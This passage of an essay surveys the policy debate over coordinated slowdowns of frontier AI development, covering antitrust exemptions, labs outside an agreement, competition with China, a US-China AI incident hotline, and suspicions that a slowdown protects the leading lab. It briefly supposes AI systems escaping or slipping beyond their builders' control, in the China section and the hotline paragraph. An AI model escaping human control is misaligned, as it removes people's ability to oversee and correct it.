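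In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure the safety talks. Their suspicion is understandable, since the companies asking for permission to coordinate are among the largest in the industry and a conversation about safety could easily turn to prices, customers or how to keep out newcomers.

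The antitrust problem is real but limited. Companies in many industries write technical standards together, and agreeing on how to test a model is much less suspect than agreeing on when to release it. If Congress limited the pace of development, the labs wouldn't need their own agreement to slow down. A broad exemption is therefore most useful to labs that want to slow down without waiting for a law.

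### Labs outside the agreement

An agreement among three or four labs would leave out others that could catch up. The others include Thinking Machines, a newer lab whose chief scientist, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, signed the July statement, as well as strong developers in China. An outsider two years behind would do little to undermine a one-year slowdown, but one three months behind would soon take the lead. The labs that had slowed down would then have to decide whether to let it stay ahead.

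Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies can either stop and let "less conscientious people take their place" or carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm. An agreement among enough companies would give them a third option, but each company has to believe that the others will join.

### China as an obstacle

The most common reason to doubt that enough rivals would join is China. Axios quotes the US Treasury as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump says much the same. If American labs slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the world might get the same dangerous AI a little later, from companies that American regulators can't inspect. Amodei builds his plan around this worry. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines to make them, and to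 stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them in foreign data centres. A bigger lead over China would give American labs more time to be careful.

China's commerce ministry rejected the essay within two days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Amodei proposed to cooperate with China on safety while keeping it as far behind as possible. One can defend both policies, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while competing in almost everything else. But China has less reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it in second place.

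Other writers think the Chinese threat is an excuse. Rendall and colleagues argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and that the United States could provoke the race it fears by declaring that one is under way. They add that the winner of such a race may be unable to control what it has built, in which case it would make little difference who came first.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control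 it.

Competition with China is a stronger argument against a long halt by American labs alone than against a moderate slowdown. Mowshowitz, who agreed, reports that Amodei argued in November that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to hold China back. Someone who thinks the lead is only a few months will be less willing to give any of it up. But no American government has yet made China a serious offer to slow down, so the claim that China would never do so is a prediction about how it would respond to one.

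### What the two governments have discussed

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

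An earlier understanding was just as narrow. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding does not limit how fast labs can build more capable models.

### Does a slowdown suit the leader?

Many people suspected Amodei of trying to protect Anthropic's position. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but says that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they got in the company's way. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters in a row, and Karpf remarks that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

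DeepMind's founders were open to the same suspicion in 2015, because they led the field when they objected to a new competitor, and the leader has the most to gain if everyone else holds back. Their fear of a race could still have been right, since the leader is often the first to see a danger.

Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on the rule. If every lab may improve its models only at a certain rate, the others cannot overtake the leader. If no lab may go beyond a certain level of capability until it can show that its models are safe, the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait there while its rivals catch up. Amodei's essay is compatible with both kinds of rule. He wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is more attractive to a company that is ahead than to one that is behind.

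Musk and Hassabis both supported his plan in their replies, although xAI and Google were trying to catch up at the time. This is some evidence that the plan wasn't only a way to hold rivals back. But it was easy for them to agree to a slowdown with no set date, speed or penalty.

DeepMind's founders wanted other people to stay out of the field, and they never managed to give outsiders any real control over their own lab. Amodei's plan, by contrast, would restrict Anthropic as well, and evaluators could check whether the company was complying. If a rule really binds the company that proposed it, rivals don't need to trust that company's motives.
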